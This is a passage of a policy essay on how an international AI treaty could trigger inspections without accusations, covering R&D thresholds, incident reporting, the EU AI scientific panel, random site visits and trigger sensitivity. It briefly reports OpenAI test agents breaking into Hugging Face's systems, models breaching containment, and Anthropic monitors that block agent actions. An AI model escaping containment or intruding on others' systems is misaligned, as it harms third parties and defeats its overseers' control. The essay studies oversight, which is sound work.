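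The next review led to a disagreement over a threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low risk, but it was "plausible" that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold. METR could say this without accusing anyone of cheating because Anthropic had invited the review and the two disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

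But METR depended on Anthropic for that access and could not publish everything it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The United States and China would have even more reason to withhold such evidence from each other.

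Suppose China reports that AI leads 15% of the work at its main laboratory, but American intelligence suggests 40%. The threshold for a check is 25%, so China's report doesn't trigger one. To get a check, the United States would then still have to accuse China of reporting a false figure, with the same worries about exposing its sources and being wrong.

The best way to do this is to audit every figure on a schedule, whether or not anyone doubts it, so that an audit implies no suspicion. Anthropic plans something similar. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A state that allowed this in its laboratories would find it much harder to report 15% when the true figure was 40%. But states would be least willing to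 allow it in their most secret laboratories.

An agreement could also use a quantity that is easier to check, such as computing power, which Anthropic calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In the check that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre would keep a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the work to see whether the register is accurate. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Re-running the work would require a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The check would measure the size of training runs, so it would not reveal how much of the research AI had done.

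Members would also have to resist moving the threshold when someone crossed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. A treaty would at least stop a company from doing either on its own.

### A duty to report

Under a reporting duty, the party that had the problem is the first to report it. For instance, a developer whose model escapes its test environment has to tell the authorities within a set time, and the report itself leads to questions or a visit. Foreign governments can then respond to an admission without having to produce their own evidence.

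The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Other fields have long used incident reports. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which learned to manage dangerous systems partly through such reports. The panel was examining a case from summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

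The obvious weakness of a reporting duty is that a company may hide an incident or not know about it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters for chemical and biological questions, which the company had not noticed earlier. A reporting duty could not have produced a report during those months. A company that looks hard for problems and reports ten may also appear more dangerous than one that looks for none.

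The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI rules, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time their models had breached containment, rather than just waiting for reports. In November campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

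Reports from more than one party would reduce the problem. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. If a victim like Hugging Face reported a break-in and the developer did not, the mismatch could start a check automatically. The agreement could then penalize the failure to report, which is much easier to prove than a plan to cheat.

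Starting checks without an accusation would work best for incidents with an outside victim. An accident inside a military laboratory might have no witnesses except employees who could go to prison for talking, and the government would have to report on itself. Syria was required to declare its chemical weapons but left out part of its programme for 11 years.

### A decision by a technical body

A treaty could also let a body of experts decide that something needs checking. The EU has one for AI, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government.

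The European Commission's *Article 90* describes how the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's conditions for a model with systemic risk, such as the computing threshold. A simple majority can approve an alert, which must identify the developer's contact point and give the facts and reasons behind it.

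This is a lower standard than the Biological Weapons Convention sets for a complaint, and close to the one for a chemical challenge inspection.

After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and ask the developer to take measures. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings further duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

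Under the *EU AI Act*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also take a milder step if a third of its members agree, which is to ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The AI Office can refuse that request.

There were no reports of a qualified alert by early December 2026. This is little evidence of whether the panel is willing to issue one, because it was only six months old. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission had originally planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers began, but the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year.

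The AI Office has also managed without alerts. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and published accounts of them mention no alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes how the panel's experts contributed questions to the requests about loss of control sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Alerts may stay rare, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's special inspections, because ordinary questions usually come first. The rarity of alerts would matter less than the disuse of challenge inspections, since the Commission can start asking questions without an alert.

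An international version would let a government pass its suspicion to the experts without being publicly identified. The experts would still be accusing someone, but they have no diplomatic or trade relations to protect, and raising the alarm is their job. Governments might still choose timid experts, or the politicians above them might ignore the alert, as the veto in the draft superintelligence agreement would allow. An agreement could avoid this by letting the expert body order a visit itself unless a vote blocked it.

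The European Commission's task is also easier than a treaty body's because it regulates companies that want to sell in Europe, and can fine them or shut them out of the market. A treaty body that alerted members to a secret Chinese or American project would have no comparable power over the government responsible, which could refuse to cooperate or leave the treaty.

### A random draw

Inspectors could also visit a fixed number of declared sites each year, as under New START's quota, but the sites would be drawn at random so that no government chooses them.

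Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors at an AI data centre could count the chips, compare the total with the number declared and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but the host government would have to be willing to admit foreign inspectors.

Suppose members declare 100 data centres and inspectors choose 20 at random from the full list each year. Each site has a 20% chance of a visit in any one year. The chance that it goes three years without a visit is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so its chance of at least one visit in that time is about 49%.

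| What might happen | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit a given declared site | 20% | 49% |
| They catch cheating there, if a visit exposes it half the time | 10% | 27% |
| They visit at least one of five declared sites where a country is cheating | 68% | 97% |
| They visit an undeclared site | 0% | 0% |

A government that cheats at one declared site might accept these odds, but one that cheats at five probably would not. A visit that finds nothing also doesn't embarrass anyone, because no one predicted a violation. But most visits go to honest operators, who have to protect their secrets and interrupt their work each time.

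A random draw also ignores what governments already know. If the United States suspects one of the 100 sites, that site still has only a 20% chance of being inspected this year. Members could instead choose ten of the 20 sites to visit and draw the other ten from the remaining 90. Choosing the suspected site would guarantee a visit, and each site that nobody chose would still have about an 11% chance. If the inspectors published a single list without saying which sites were drawn, the host could not tell which visits reflected a suspicion.

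The last row of the table stays the same no matter how many visits the members fund. Inspectors could visit all 100 listed sites every month and never enter an unlisted one. The negotiators of the chemical treaty added challenge inspections for this reason.

Counting chips could trigger some checks without an accusation. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Suppose sales records show that a country has received a million advanced chips, but inspectors find only 970,000 at its declared sites. The missing 30,000 could automatically prompt questions, without any government having to explain how it became suspicious. But the records would not cover smuggled chips or chips made in a secret factory, and they would not show which building the missing chips were in.

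### Triggers that fire too often, or never

An AI agreement with a very sensitive trigger would produce more reports than its inspectors could handle. One Anthropic system, which checks what AI agents are about to do, blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or over 20,000 actions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家. If Anthropic had to report every flag to an international body, that body would receive about 100,000 notices a week from a single company. Reporting only the 50 that reach a human reviewer would let the company decide what the inspectors learned.

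A trigger's sensitivity should depend on the kind of check it starts. Suppose there are 200 data centres and two of them are breaking the rules. A sensitive test catches 90% of violators but also flags 10% of honest sites, while a strict test catches 30% and flags 1%.

| | Sensitive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sites flagged | About 20 | About 2 |
| Violators flagged, on average | 1.8 | 0.6 |
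| Share of flags that are correct | About 8% | About 23% |

The sensitive test is clearly better if a flag leads only to a few questions and a look at the power meter, since the false alarms would take an afternoon from each of 20 honest operators. But if a flag brings foreign inspectors and a claim that the host is endangering the world, 20 false alarms could wreck the agreement. Members would then insist on the strict test, which has about an even chance of missing both violators. A still stricter trigger may hardly ever be met, as with special inspections.

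An agreement could therefore start with triggers that are easily met and lead to mild checks, and reserve intrusive inspections for discrepancies that the mild checks don't explain. This would reduce the occasions for an accusation, but no design would eliminate them.

| Trigger | When it works without an accusation | When somebody must still accuse |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | The figures are honest, or outsiders audit all of them | A member believes that a figure is false and no audit can test it |
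| Duty to report | The developer, a victim or an employee comes forward | Everyone who knows stays silent |
| Technical body | It can order a check itself | It needs the members' approval, or lacks the evidence |
| Random or quota inspection | The site is on the declared list | The site is not on the list |

A technical body comes closest to removing the need for a government to make an accusation, since it can name an unlisted building itself. But its evidence would often have to come from a government's satellites or spies, and that government might still have to defend the evidence if the host objected. Members could also allow some quota visits to undeclared places. A government would then name the building without having to give its reasons. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed this, but the host could refuse.
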